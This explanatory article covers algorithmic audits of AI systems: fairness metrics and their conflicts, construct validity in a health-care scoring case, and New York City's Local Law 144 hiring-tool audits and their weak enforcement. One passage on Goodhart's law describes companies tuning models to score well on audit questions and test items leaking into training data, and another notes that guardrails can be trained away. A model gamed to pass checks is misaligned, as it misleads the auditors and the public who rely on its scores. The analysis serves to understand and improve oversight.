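# Turning fairness and other values into tests: algorithmic audits of generative AI

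## What an audit is and how a value becomes a test

An algorithmic audit is a structured assessment of an AI system, or of the company that makes it, against a stated criterion, by someone independent of those being assessed. Some legislators require audits as proof that a product meets a legal standard, some companies commission them to find faults early, and journalists and academics carry them out without being asked. The literature on these audits goes back to about 2014, when a typical system had one job, such as scoring loan applications or ranking search results. Generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or code on request, has no fixed job, so the same model may draft a lawyer's letter and sort job applications.

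An audit also needs something to measure. Laws and company principles refer to values such as fairness, neutrality, dignity or safety, which can't be measured directly. Somebody has to operationalise the value, which means choosing a quantity to represent it, a way to measure that quantity and a rule for interpreting the result. These choices determine much of what the audit can find, and other people have often made them before the auditor starts work.

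### Audits, evaluations, certificates and impact assessments

Writers mostly agree on what an audit is but differ on how much weight to give independence. *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar, 2024) defines an audit as an independent and structured check of how far a system's design, properties or effects meet the standards, laws and norms that apply to it. *Auditing AI* (2026), an MIT Press book by the Marquand House Collective, defines it as a rigorous evaluation of the claims, expectations or standards that attach to a system. Diakopoulos (2026) starts from this second definition in *Auditing AI Behavior* and treats independence as the main issue in choosing an auditor. He would rather call a product team's check of its own product an "evaluation" or "assurance".

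Mökander and colleagues point out that outsiders doubt the results of such internal evaluations because the company is reporting on itself, and that managers can ignore recommendations that threaten the business. But in-house staff can see everything, which gives them a large advantage over external auditors, whose access is limited.

A certificate may rest on an audit, but it also needs a standard that exists before the assessment begins and an institution that protects the integrity of the process. Without a standard, an auditor can still usefully ask open-ended questions about what might go wrong. Mökander and colleagues call this a risk audit, as distinct from a compliance audit.

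An impact assessment usually comes from the deployer, the organisation that intends to use the system. One example is the fundamental-rights impact assessment in the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. As Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) describe it in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, certain deployers must set out the context of use, the groups that the system may affect, the risks, and how they will mitigate those risks and provide redress. The Act encourages deployers to involve those groups "where appropriate" but does not require it. The assessment is the deployer's account of its own plans, which an auditor could later compare with what happened.

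An audit produces information, as Diakopoulos stresses, and a regulator, a court, a newspaper or a customer then has to do something with it.

### Three layers, and the access each one needs

Generative systems reach the public through a chain of companies. A developer trains a general-purpose model, and other firms adapt it to uses the developer did not choose. Mökander and colleagues propose auditing the developer's organisation, the model, and the finished application.

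The proposed audits look for six classes of harm listed by Laura Weidinger and colleagues. These are discrimination; information hazards, such as leaks of private data; misinformation; malicious use, such as scams and fake pornography; harms of human-computer interaction, such as people trusting a human-seeming system too much; and automation and environmental harms. Discrimination covers both allocative harm, in which a system withholds a good such as a job or a loan from members of a group, and representational harm, in which it depicts the group in a demeaning, stereotyped or erasing way.

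A governance audit examines the developer's procedures, incentives and quality management. The auditors review how the company built the model and for what purpose, check that this is documented, and identify who is responsible for each kind of failure. They need the deepest access of the three: to staff, premises, internal documents and sometimes the training data, normally under a non-disclosure agreement. Managers get the full report, which usually stays private, while regulators and the firms that build on the model get versions written for them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also covers whole organisations, and sets out graded levels of assurance for outside assessment of the leading AI companies' safety and security practices.

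The model audit takes place after a model's initial training and before anyone adapts it. Auditors need roughly the same access as the model's own engineers. They can alter its parameters and inspect its training data, but they are not entitled to examine the company's internal affairs. Mökander and colleagues propose testing only properties that are linked to a known risk, carry over to later uses, and can be measured with existing tools. Their examples are performance, resistance to the extraction of training data, and robustness to unexpected input. This audit mostly leaves out discrimination. An auditor can trace a model's bias to its training data, but what counts as unjust discrimination depends on the setting and jurisdiction where the model is eventually used.

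So discrimination is mainly a matter for the application audit. In one part of that audit, auditors check whether the product's purpose is lawful and within the uses that the model's developer intended. In the other, they assess the product's effects on users, groups and the environment, whatever its purpose, both before release and continuously afterward. They generally need only ordinary access through the product's programming interface, and sometimes the input data as well. But Diakopoulos adds that access should match the question the auditor wants to answer. For example, testing whether further training can remove a model's safety guardrails requires the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

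The layers depend on one another. Nobody can check whether a product stays within a model's intended uses unless the developer has written those uses down, and the governance audit checks that the developer has done so.

Mökander and colleagues acknowledge major limits to their blueprint. They question what a robustness score of seven out of ten would mean, since normative concepts are hard to quantify. They find no established institutions for independent audits of generative AI, and they note that some ways of paying auditors carry a greater risk of collusion than others. A fixed procedure will also become outdated quickly as systems become more autonomous. The most important limit on what an audit can promise is that a model can cause harm while working exactly as its makers intended. A translator or illustrator may lose work to such a model, and an audit cannot help that person. Mökander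 and colleagues write that harms of this kind will probably need social and political reform.

### Six steps from a value to a verdict

Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, divide measurement into four steps, following earlier work by Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues. Evaluators name a broad concept and the setting in which it matters, define the concept explicitly, devise a metric, and apply it to data. To turn the measurement into a verdict, they must then set a threshold and decide what to do. All of these steps require judgement, as an example from US health care shows, although the algorithm involved is predictive rather than generative.

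American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex conditions extra nursing attention and appointments. Places in these programmes cost money, so the health systems use commercial software to pick the patients who will benefit most. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people a year. In 2019 Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used tools in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, using its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital. They also had the tool's inputs, the target it was trained to predict, and the patients' later medical records, which outside researchers rarely get.

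The concept to be measured was how much a patient would benefit from extra care. Estimating this for each patient is a hard causal problem, so health systems adopted an easier definition, that the patients with the greatest needs benefit the most. This is plausible, but a patient may be too ill for a care manager to help.

The developer chose a patient's total medical spending in the following year as its metric. Obermeyer and colleagues call this choice reasonable, since the programmes exist partly to save money, and most of the industry did the same. The developer could instead have predicted spending on emergencies and hospital stays, which better care might avoid, or the number of chronic conditions that flare up in a year.

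The data came from the previous year's insurance claims and covered age, sex, diagnoses, medication and costs, but not race. Claims only record care that people received, though, so someone who could not get to a clinic would have no claim for that visit.

The hospital then applied two thresholds to the score. It automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme, and referred those above the 55th to their own doctors for consideration. A threshold needs a justification, which depends on how the system is used. Truong and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that produces offensive content in 1 percent of its replies. That rate may be acceptable in a general assistant, but it would be grounds for keeping a mental-health service off the market.

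Doctors largely made the final decision about enrolment, but their choices changed the share of Black patients only slightly. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3 percent in a simulation that enrolled patients with similar scores at random.

### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the concept it is meant to measure. To test it, Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with patients' actual health, which they chose to measure by the number of active chronic conditions. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 such conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients were also sicker at equal scores on measures of blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia.

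The cause was the choice of spending as the target. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less because they received less care. The researchers suggest several reasons for this, including transport, work and childcare demands, distrust of the health system and the behaviour of doctors. The score predicted spending well, so an auditor who compared predicted with actual costs would have found almost nothing wrong. In the top 5 percent of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059.

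Among the patients above the 97th percentile, 17.7 percent were Black. The researchers then simulated replacing the healthier White patients just above the line with sicker Black patients just below it, one at a time, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share rose to 46.5 percent. That figure describes a hypothetical tool with no racial gap in health at the cut-off, though people often present it, as Ragnedda and Ruiu do, as the result of predicting need instead of cost. The team also trained actual predictors on the hospital's data. The highest-risk group was 14.1 percent Black when the predictor targeted cost and 26.7 percent Black when it targeted chronic conditions. This near doubling is a better guide to what changing the target can achieve. However, the new high-risk group accounted for a smaller share of all costs, 12.1 percent compared with 16.5 percent for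 the cost predictor's group.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. It then worked with the researchers to try a target that combined health with cost, which reduced excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84 percent.

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, use the case in a guide to checking validity, which they treat as a matter of degree that no single test can settle. Spending has face validity because it looks like a plausible sign of need. It does badly on content validity, which requires a measure to cover the concept and nothing else, because spending mixes sickness with access to care. It also fails on discriminant validity, because the scores reflect race. Predictive validity concerns whether a measure predicts related facts outside it, and here patients with equal predicted costs had unequal health.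 Hypothesis validity is similar, but concerns whether the measurements support what researchers already have good reason to believe about the concept. Consequential validity concerns what happens when people act on the measurements, and in this case sick patients went without help.

Convergent validity, or agreement with other measures of the same thing, needs more caution than the rest. Jacobs and Wallach warn that it can falsely reassure people when the other measures share the same flaw. The health-care case supports this warning, because when the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms of this type, it also judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

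Reliability is a separate property, which means that a measure gives similar results when nothing has changed. One New York teacher with 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 on a statistical model of teacher effectiveness one year and 96 the next. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the same framework to model graders, the language models that evaluators use to score other systems' output.

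Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that an audit that begins after an institution has chosen its objective may certify an unequal policy and lend it the authority of a technical report. They call this effect "bias laundering". They want audits to establish who set the objective and which alternatives that person considered. An outside tester could hardly do this from scores alone. Obermeyer and colleagues observe that researchers without access to the training target can document a disparity but have to guess at its cause.

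### Four definitions of fairness

Fairness is harder to define than the need for medical care, which most people could more or less agree on. Jacobs and Wallach call fairness an essentially contested concept, meaning that people understand it in different and sometimes incompatible ways. Each understanding leads to its own formula.

Suppose a tool selects people for interviews. Let G be a person's group, Y = 1 if the person is actually qualified, and Ŷ = 1 if the tool selects them. P(A | B) is the probability of A given B.

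Equal selection rates, also known as demographic parity, require the tool to select the same share of each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = b)

A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. The four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact.

Equal error rates, or equalised odds, take qualifications into account. Qualified people must have the same chance of selection in both groups, and so must unqualified people:

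P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = b), for y = 1 and for y = 0

Equal predictive value looks at the matter from the employer's side. Selection must mean the same thing whichever group a candidate comes from:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = b)

Counterfactual fairness concerns individuals. Let X be everything else that the tool knows about a person, and let Ŷ(b) be the decision that the tool would have made had that same person belonged to group b. Then, for someone in group a:

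P(Ŷ(a) = 1 | X = x, G = a) = P(Ŷ(b) = 1 | X = x, G = a)

The definition is attractive but very hard to apply, because a person of another race or sex might have gone to a different school, held different jobs and written a different letter. Evaluators would need a causal model of those differences. In practice, many instead run a name-swap test, which changes only a name or another sign of group membership and compares the outputs. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) objects that a realistic counterfactual would differ in far more than the visible text.

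### When the definitions conflict

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply, and 50 in group A and 20 in group B are qualified. A perfect selector picks exactly those 70 people, so its error rates and predictive value are the same for both groups. But group B's impact ratio is only 0.4, because its selection rate is 0.2 and group A's is 0.5.

If the employer keeps the 70 places but must select 35 people from each group, 15 qualified people in group A lose their places to 15 unqualified people in group B, even though the tool still ranks everyone perfectly. Expanding to 100 places, with 50 for each group, lets in every qualified applicant, but 30 of the 50 people selected from group B are unqualified.

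Real tools make mistakes. If a tool selects 80 percent of qualified people and 20 percent of unqualified people in both groups, its error rates are the same for each group. It selects 40 qualified and 10 unqualified applicants from group A, and 16 of each from group B. The table compares the cases, with group A's figure first.

| Tool | People selected | Share of the qualified selected | Share of the unqualified selected | Share of those selected who are qualified |
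|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect selector | 50 and 20 | 100% and 100% | 0% and 0% | 100% and 100% |
| Equal selection, 70 places | 35 and 35 | 70% and 100% | 0% and 19% | 100% and 57% |
| Equal error rates, with mistakes | 50 and 32 | 80% and 80% | 20% and 20% | 80% and 50% |

A little algebra shows that the numbers are no accident. Let p be the share of a group that is qualified, t the share of qualified people that the tool selects and f the share of unqualified people that it selects. Then:

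selection rate = t·p + f·(1 − p)

predictive value = t·p / (t·p + f·(1 − p))

Suppose a tool selects the same share t of qualified people and the same share f of unqualified people in both groups, and p is the share of a group that is qualified. The selection rates then differ by (t − f) × (p of group A − p of group B). This gap is zero only if the groups are equally qualified or if t equals f, which means the tool is no better than chance. Predictive value, the share of selected people who are qualified, also rises with p unless f is zero. So when groups differ in their share of qualified people, a tool that does better than chance but sometimes selects unqualified people can't have equal error rates and also have equal selection rates or equal predictive value.

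This result arose from a public dispute over COMPAS, a program that scores US defendants for their risk of reoffending. In 2016, reporters at ProPublica showed that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than White ones. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk score meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. ProPublica was comparing error rates, while Northpointe was comparing predictive value. When groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect score of this kind can make both equal across groups. Jacobs and Wallach see the dispute as a disagreement about values that the participants argued in mathematical terms the defendants could not follow.

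A tool can satisfy any one of these definitions on its own, so the theorem does not prove that fairness is impossible, though people sometimes cite it as proof. Greater accuracy also narrows the conflict. If the imperfect tool above selected 95 percent of the qualified and 5 percent of the unqualified, the gap in predictive value would shrink from 30 percentage points to about 12. Anthis and colleagues say that a tool in a real setting cannot meet several definitions together, even approximately, but they also list how far it can partly satisfy them as an open question.

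The theorem also doesn't show whether the figures put into it are right. Someone had to decide that 50 people in one group were qualified and 20 in the other. If that judgement came from supervisors' ratings, it may reflect the supervisors' prejudices, as Obermeyer and colleagues note of hiring algorithms. COMPAS has the same weakness, because its makers counted a new arrest as reoffending, and arrests depend on where the police look. A tool can therefore have equal error rates across groups and still be wrong about who was qualified or who reoffended.

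### Why the formulas strain on generative output

All of this assumes a yes-or-no decision, a true answer to compare it with and a known population. When a chatbot writes a bedtime story or gives career advice, there is no correct label. The output is open-ended text that changes from one attempt to the next, and it is often unclear whether or how anyone gains or loses from it. The developer also cannot list the uses in advance.

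Researchers have mostly responded by looking for associations between groups and words. Truong and colleagues analyse three such metrics, all meant to measure stereotypes. *Marked Personas* prompts a model to describe itself as, say, a Black woman and then as a White woman, and counts the words that set the marginalised group apart from the supposed norm. A test of "counterfactual sentiment" has the model complete a sentence about a friend many times, repeats this with only the friend's occupation or a similar attribute changed, and measures the distance between the two sets of sentiment scores. A third metric looks up each word in a list of words that psychologists have rated for emotion.

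The results do not share a scale, so nobody can say whether a given count of marked words is worse than a given distance in sentiment. None of the three metrics comes with a threshold for an acceptable result. Sentiment software may also rate patronising praise as positive. All three rest on the assumption that every group should get identical treatment, even when the groups are occupations. If a model writes about a miserable janitor and a relaxed office worker, the metric gives the same score whether the difference is prejudice or a fair reflection of pay and hours.

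Anthis and colleagues argue that even with perfect metrics and methods, nobody could make a general-purpose language model fair in general. One of their reasons is that removing race or sex from the inputs, a common approach in lending, can't work with ordinary text, which is full of both. A sentence saying that Alice found a trip to South America easy because she grew up in Portugal stops making sense without the word "Portugal."

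Fairness also requires different things for different tasks. A lender should perhaps not know an applicant's sex, but a doctor may need to know a patient's, and a model helping someone write an email about a dispute at work may need that information too. Removing it from a model to suit the lender makes the model worse for the other uses. Anthis and colleagues also cite a result by Lechner and colleagues that no non-trivial model can be fair across every population to which someone might apply it. When developers chain models together, two components that each pass a fairness test may form a system that fails.

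Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is informal, made without mathematics, and that a new framework, perhaps one designed for general-purpose systems, could overcome it. Still, the argument seems strong enough to invalidate any certificate that declares a language model "fair" without further description. It is a much weaker objection to an audit of one hiring tool, in one city, for one kind of job. Anthis and colleagues recommend evaluations tied to real uses, with developers sharing data on how people use their models.

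Truong and colleagues offer a method for exactly that kind of evaluation. They adapt a principle from political philosophy, Fair Equality of Chances, and ask evaluators to specify three things for each use: the harm or benefit at stake; the morally arbitrary factors, s, which should make no difference; and the morally decisive factors, d, which may justify a difference. A system h is fair if, for every level of d and any two values s and s′,

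Fʰ( · | s, d) = Fʰ( · | s′, d)

where Fʰ is the distribution of the harm or benefit that the system produces. In words, people who are alike in what matters face the same prospects, whatever their group.

The formula covers some of the older definitions. If selection is the benefit and nothing justifies a difference, it becomes equal selection rates, and if real qualifications can justify a difference, it becomes equal error rates. Much of the dispute over metrics is therefore about what belongs in d, which is easier to argue about in public than a formula. Truong and colleagues do not claim to settle that dispute. They point out that a paid subscription may look like a decent reason for better service, but less so once one considers who can afford it.

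Both papers reject a universal test in favor of one for each context, so they disagree less than their titles suggest. They differ more on how to handle the number of contexts. Anthis and colleagues doubt that human effort can ever cover them all. They see some hope in using AI systems as evaluators, but warn that these have biases of their own. Truong and colleagues would set priorities by how common and severe a harm is and whom it affects, with people from the affected groups helping to decide. They also rule out some questions altogether. For example, they see no point in asking whether an image generator treats groups evenly when it makes sexually explicit pictures of real people, because they consider the use itself wrong.

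A valid test can stop being valid. Goodhart's law, which Mökander and colleagues apply to AI audits, holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. A company that knows its model must score well on certain questions can improve the model's answers to those questions and change nothing else. The company may not even intend to cheat. Truong and colleagues warn that if the test questions end up in the training data, the score no longer shows how the model behaves in real use.

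## New York City's law on bias audits of hiring tools

Hiring is one of the easier places to measure fairness, because a screening tool makes a definite decision about a known list of people. New York City was the first jurisdiction in the world to require such a measurement by law. *Local Law 144 of 2021* forbids employers and employment agencies from screening people with an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The City Council passed the law in November 2021. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) issued two rounds of draft rules before it began enforcing the law on July 5, 2023.

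### What an employer must do

The employer must post a summary of the audit and the date it began using the tool on the jobs section of its website. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will do so and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

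These duties fall on the employer even when it rents the tool from a software company, as most do. The city can regulate employers within its borders but has little power over developers elsewhere. A vendor may still commission an audit of its own product and let customers rely on the results. A lawsuit against Workday, a large maker of hiring software, is testing whether discrimination law applies directly to vendors.

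The auditor must not have helped to build, sell or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. Almost anyone else can do the audit. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the agency's official FAQ, confirms that the agency keeps no list of approved auditors. California tried to fill this gap with its own laws in 2026.

Auditors have to compare sexes, racial and ethnic groups, and combinations of the two, such as Asian women. They don't have to look at age, disability or pregnancy, although employers have long discriminated on those grounds too.

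### Which tools the law covers

The law covers a tool if it uses machine learning or a similar technique to produce a "simplified output", such as a score, tag, recommendation or ranking, that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in screening. Under DCWP's narrow definition of "substantially assist or replace", this happens only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion that people reached by other means.

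The definitions do not mention language models, but they can be applied to one. Suppose a recruiter gives a language model 200 applications and asks it to rank them. The rules list rankings among the outputs they cover, such as a ranking of candidates by how well their cover letters match the job description. The model learned from data how to weight its inputs, so it probably meets the technical part of the definition. Whether it meets the rest depends on how the recruiter uses the ranking.

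The law applies if she interviews the top ten and considers nothing else, or if she considers other things but gives the ranking the most weight. It also applies if her colleagues have already picked ten people by hand and she then uses the software to remove those who are not a "good fit", an example from DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023). The law does not apply if the ranking counts for no more than her own reading of the applications, even if the same model puts the same people at the top.

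The law also doesn't cover a model that searches a database for people to invite to apply, because those people have not yet applied. It seems not to cover a model that summarises CVs without scoring or recommending anyone, though a slanted summary could harm an applicant as much as a low score.

### The impact ratio

The main figure in every audit is the impact ratio. If 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, then:

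selection rate for men = 50 / 100 = 0.5

selection rate for women = 40 / 100 = 0.4

impact ratio for women = 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8

The men's ratio is 1 because they have the highest selection rate. The women's ratio is 0.8, exactly at the limit of the four-fifths rule, which comes from federal guidelines of 1978. If one fewer woman had advanced, the women's ratio would have been 0.78.

One person can change the impact ratio much more in a small group. The City of New York's rules include a sample audit of about 2,600 applicants, in which 7 of 17 Native American women advance and have an impact ratio of 0.789. If 8 had advanced, the ratio would have been 0.90. The rules let an auditor leave a group out of the impact ratio calculations if it makes up less than 2 percent of the data, as this one does, but the summary must give the group's numbers and the reason for leaving it out. This avoids meaningless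 ratios, but the smallest groups often have no ratio as a result.

Some tools score applicants and leave the employer to choose the cut-off. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants, and uses that share in place of the selection rate. Few employers use the median as their cut-off, so this method can miss large differences in who is selected. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median. The impact ratio is then 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.25, but the rules don't require the auditor to calculate it.

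### Why there is no pass mark

Another sample audit in the rules covers a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", and Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33. The rules attach no consequence to this ratio. DCWP confirms that Local Law 144 doesn't require employers to act on an audit's results, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and keep using the tool.

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes how the law was supposed to work. Job seekers would see the audit figures and avoid employers with biased tools, which would push employers and vendors towards fairer ones. Discrimination was already illegal, and the city's Commission on Human Rights and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission were responsible for pursuing it. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) checks that the audit and the notices exist, and passes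 complaints of discrimination to the Commission on Human Rights.

There is also a decent argument against a pass mark. The EEOC calls the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb", and equal selection rates are only one of several definitions of fairness that can conflict. A low ratio is a reason to look more closely at a tool, and a court would want to know whether the tool measures something the job requires.

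Job seekers are the weak point, because someone who needs work can't easily turn down an employer over a table of ratios. They have nothing to compare the table with, since no law requires employers to disclose how biased their human recruiters are. Wright and colleagues also note that nobody has promised employers protection from discrimination claims based on the figures they publish. So an employer who posts a ratio of 0.6 may be giving evidence to a future plaintiff.

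### What the published audits contain

The most thorough study of the results is *Auditing the Audits*, by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), two of whom work at the American Civil Liberties Union. They looked for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024 and found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one type of job as one audit. The search took six people hundreds of hours, because the city keeps no central collection. Some companies had also overwritten old audits by posting new ones at the same web address.

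In 53 percent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with a large majority of the ratios being acceptable, because a full audit has 23 of them: two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for the combinations. In an earlier and smaller collection of audits by Wright and colleagues, only about 4 percent of the ratios were at or below 0.8. If each of 23 ratios had an independent 4 percent chance of being that low, about 61 percent of audits would contain at least one. Some of the low ratios will also be noise from tiny groups.

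Chance may not explain all of the low ratios. Gerchick and colleagues also looked at each set of results separately, counting one tool's breakdowns by sex and by race as two sets. In 23 percent of these sets, at least one ratio fell below 0.8. In 41 percent of those cases, a non-White group's rate was less than four-fifths of a White group's, while the others showed no clear pattern. None of the low ratios came from comparing men with women alone.

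The quality of the audits is a bigger problem than the ratios. An impact ratio can't be higher than 1 by definition, but 54 percent of the audits had at least one that was, usually because the auditor didn't use the most selected group as the basis for comparison. The researchers could not find the date when the employer began using the tool, which the law requires, in 86 percent of the audits, and they could not tell what job the tool was for in 62 percent.

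Auditors are supposed to use historical data, meaning records of how the tool treated real applicants, and about three quarters of the reports used it. But the rules allow auditors to pool records from several employers, who may use different cut-offs and hire for different jobs, and readers usually can't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. The same figures sometimes appeared in different employers' reports. For example, reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on HireVue's hiring tools seem to include results from the same analyses.

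When there are too few real records for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data instead, and 16 percent of the reports did. DCWP has not set requirements for test data or defined statistical significance. At least one auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator, so those scores contain no information about the tool. Another set of test data gave exactly the same selection rate for every group.

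### Applicants whose race or sex is unknown

Applicants often decline to give their race or sex. In 83 percent of the audits, this information was missing for some of the people the tool had assessed, and in several it was missing for well over half of them. The auditor must report the number of people with missing information but leaves them out of the calculations. DCWP does not allow auditors to guess the missing details from names or by any other method.

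Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much difference the missing people could make. Take one group, and let n be its known applicants, s the number of them who were selected, and x the number of applicants whose group is unknown. Suppose that all x belong to this group. The selection rate is lowest if none of them was selected and highest if all of them were:

s / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

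Dividing both ends by the published rate of the most selected group gives the range for the impact ratio.

In the earlier example, 40 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men advanced. Suppose another 20 people applied without stating their sex, and all of them were women. If none advanced, the women's selection rate would be 40/120, or 0.33, and their impact ratio 0.67. If all advanced, the rate would be 60/120, or 0.5, and the ratio 1. So the published ratio of 0.8 is compatible with anything from a clear breach of the four-fifths rule to equal selection rates.

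The applicants who left the question blank are unlikely to have all belonged to one group, so the researchers tried a milder assumption, that the unknown applicants have the same mix of groups as the known ones. In the example, 10 of the 20 would be women. With the men's rate held at 0.5, the women's ratio would lie between 0.73 (40/110 divided by 0.5) and 0.91 (50/110 divided by 0.5).

| Assumption about the 20 unknown applicants | Lowest ratio for women | Highest ratio for women |
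|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in a published audit | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| All are women | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Half are women, like the known applicants | 0.73 | 0.91 |

When the researchers applied the extreme assumption to the real audits, 70 percent of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8, compared with 28 percent under the milder one. Both figures presumably include ratios that were already below 0.8 as published, and neither is an estimate of how many tools are biased. The researchers preferred the extreme version because it assumes the least, and because studies of how such data is collected suggest that people who withhold their details are not a typical sample. The gap between the two figures is a good reason for auditors to report more about the people they leave out. The vendor's records should show whether those people advanced, even if they don't show which group each person belongs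 to, and reporting that alone would narrow the range.

### Null compliance

Published audits are scarce. About five months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 students act as job seekers and search the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5 percent) and notices to applicants from 13 (3 percent).

Wright and colleagues argue that nobody outside the companies can know whether the other 95 percent were breaking the law, because a missing audit has several possible explanations. They call this situation "null compliance". An employer with no audit on its website may not use such a tool at all, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. It may have sent its notices by email, or put the audit somewhere the students didn't look. Other explanations are less innocent. The employer may never have heard of the law, may be using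 the tool while it looks for an auditor, or may have received its audit and decided that publishing it was too risky.

The small number of audits is largely due to the law's narrow definition of a covered tool. Two employers can use identical software and have different duties, depending on how much weight each says it gives to the output, and the law has no formal procedure for challenging what they say. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies, while more than 98 percent of these companies use applicant tracking software, according to an industry report. This gap may overstate noncompliance, because much of that software may only store applications, or may rank them for a recruiter who gives the ranking little weight.

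Null compliance also affects how to interpret the published audits. A company with a bad result has a strong reason not to publish it. Wright and colleagues calculate that ignoring the law could cost at most $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day, and a discrimination case could cost much more. They suggest that companies' freedom not to publish may explain why nearly all the ratios they saw were above 0.8. If so, the published audits overrepresent favorable results, and their averages don't describe hiring tools in New York as a whole.

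### Enforcement

An agency with the power to ask questions could settle some of this. For the first two years, DCWP mostly waited for complaints, which was a poor strategy because violations are hard for applicants to notice. When Gerchick and colleagues published their study in 2025, they knew of no enforcement action under the law.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published a review of the work of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) from July 2023 to June 2025. The law firm DLA Piper summarises the review in *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. They also made test calls about hiring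 tools to 311, the city's information line, and 75 percent of the calls were misrouted and never reached DCWP, so the small number of complaints was weak evidence that employers were obeying the law.

The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". Agency staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office when they judged possible violations. The 17 cases are potential violations by companies that had at least published something, so the review of those 32 audits could not show how many employers should have published an audit and did not.

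DLA Piper reports that DCWP accepted most of the recommendations and promised to route complaints properly, train its staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask them to demonstrate their tools. The demonstrations matter most for null compliance, because they could show an inspector how a recruiter actually uses a ranking.

The agency got a new commissioner in January 2026, Sam Levine, who had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. His first initiatives were about consumer fees and subscriptions, according to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership*. In February, DCWP (2026) sent compliance notices to more than 270 employment agencies in a campaign called "Fee Free February". By October he was presenting an AI strategy that relied on enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's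 *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). In November, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) described a bigger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, listed algorithmic decisions among the agency's priorities, and advised companies to inventory their hiring tools.

Law firms that sell compliance advice have some interest in making enforcement sound imminent. Their accounts show that DCWP now has more capacity and wants to use it, but they don't show how many employers it has pursued over a bias audit. The rules have hardly changed. In August 2026 the agency's web page on the law still offered the 2023 rule and guidance, with a note that enforcement "will begin" on July 5, 2023. Through the City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026), the City Council has ordered a study of how such tools affect employees.

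### Are the audits theatre?

Some critics think audits of this kind do more harm than good. *Fairness Audits as Theater*, an essay on ICLR Blogposts, a site linked to a machine-learning conference, makes this case about audits in general and doesn't discuss New York. It argues that auditors choose metrics their clients can pass, that they study an algorithm apart from its surroundings, and that a finished audit makes a system look legitimate without requiring anyone to fix anything.

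The complaint about metrics doesn't fit New York well, because the city chose the metric and auditors can't replace it with a more lenient one. Auditors and their clients can still choose the data, and the random scores show how much freedom this gives them. The complaint about surroundings fits better, since an audit that uses pooled records and a median cut-off may have little to do with how any one employer hires.

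The charge that the audits give hiring tools false legitimacy has the most evidence. Gerchick and colleagues found a vendor who wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". The public version of that audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. Another report relied entirely on test data and marked every result in green, for "clear". One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic details for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. The law sets no pass mark, so the companies made up these verdicts themselves. In 2023, news outlets added to the false impression by reporting that employers would have to prove their software was free of bias.

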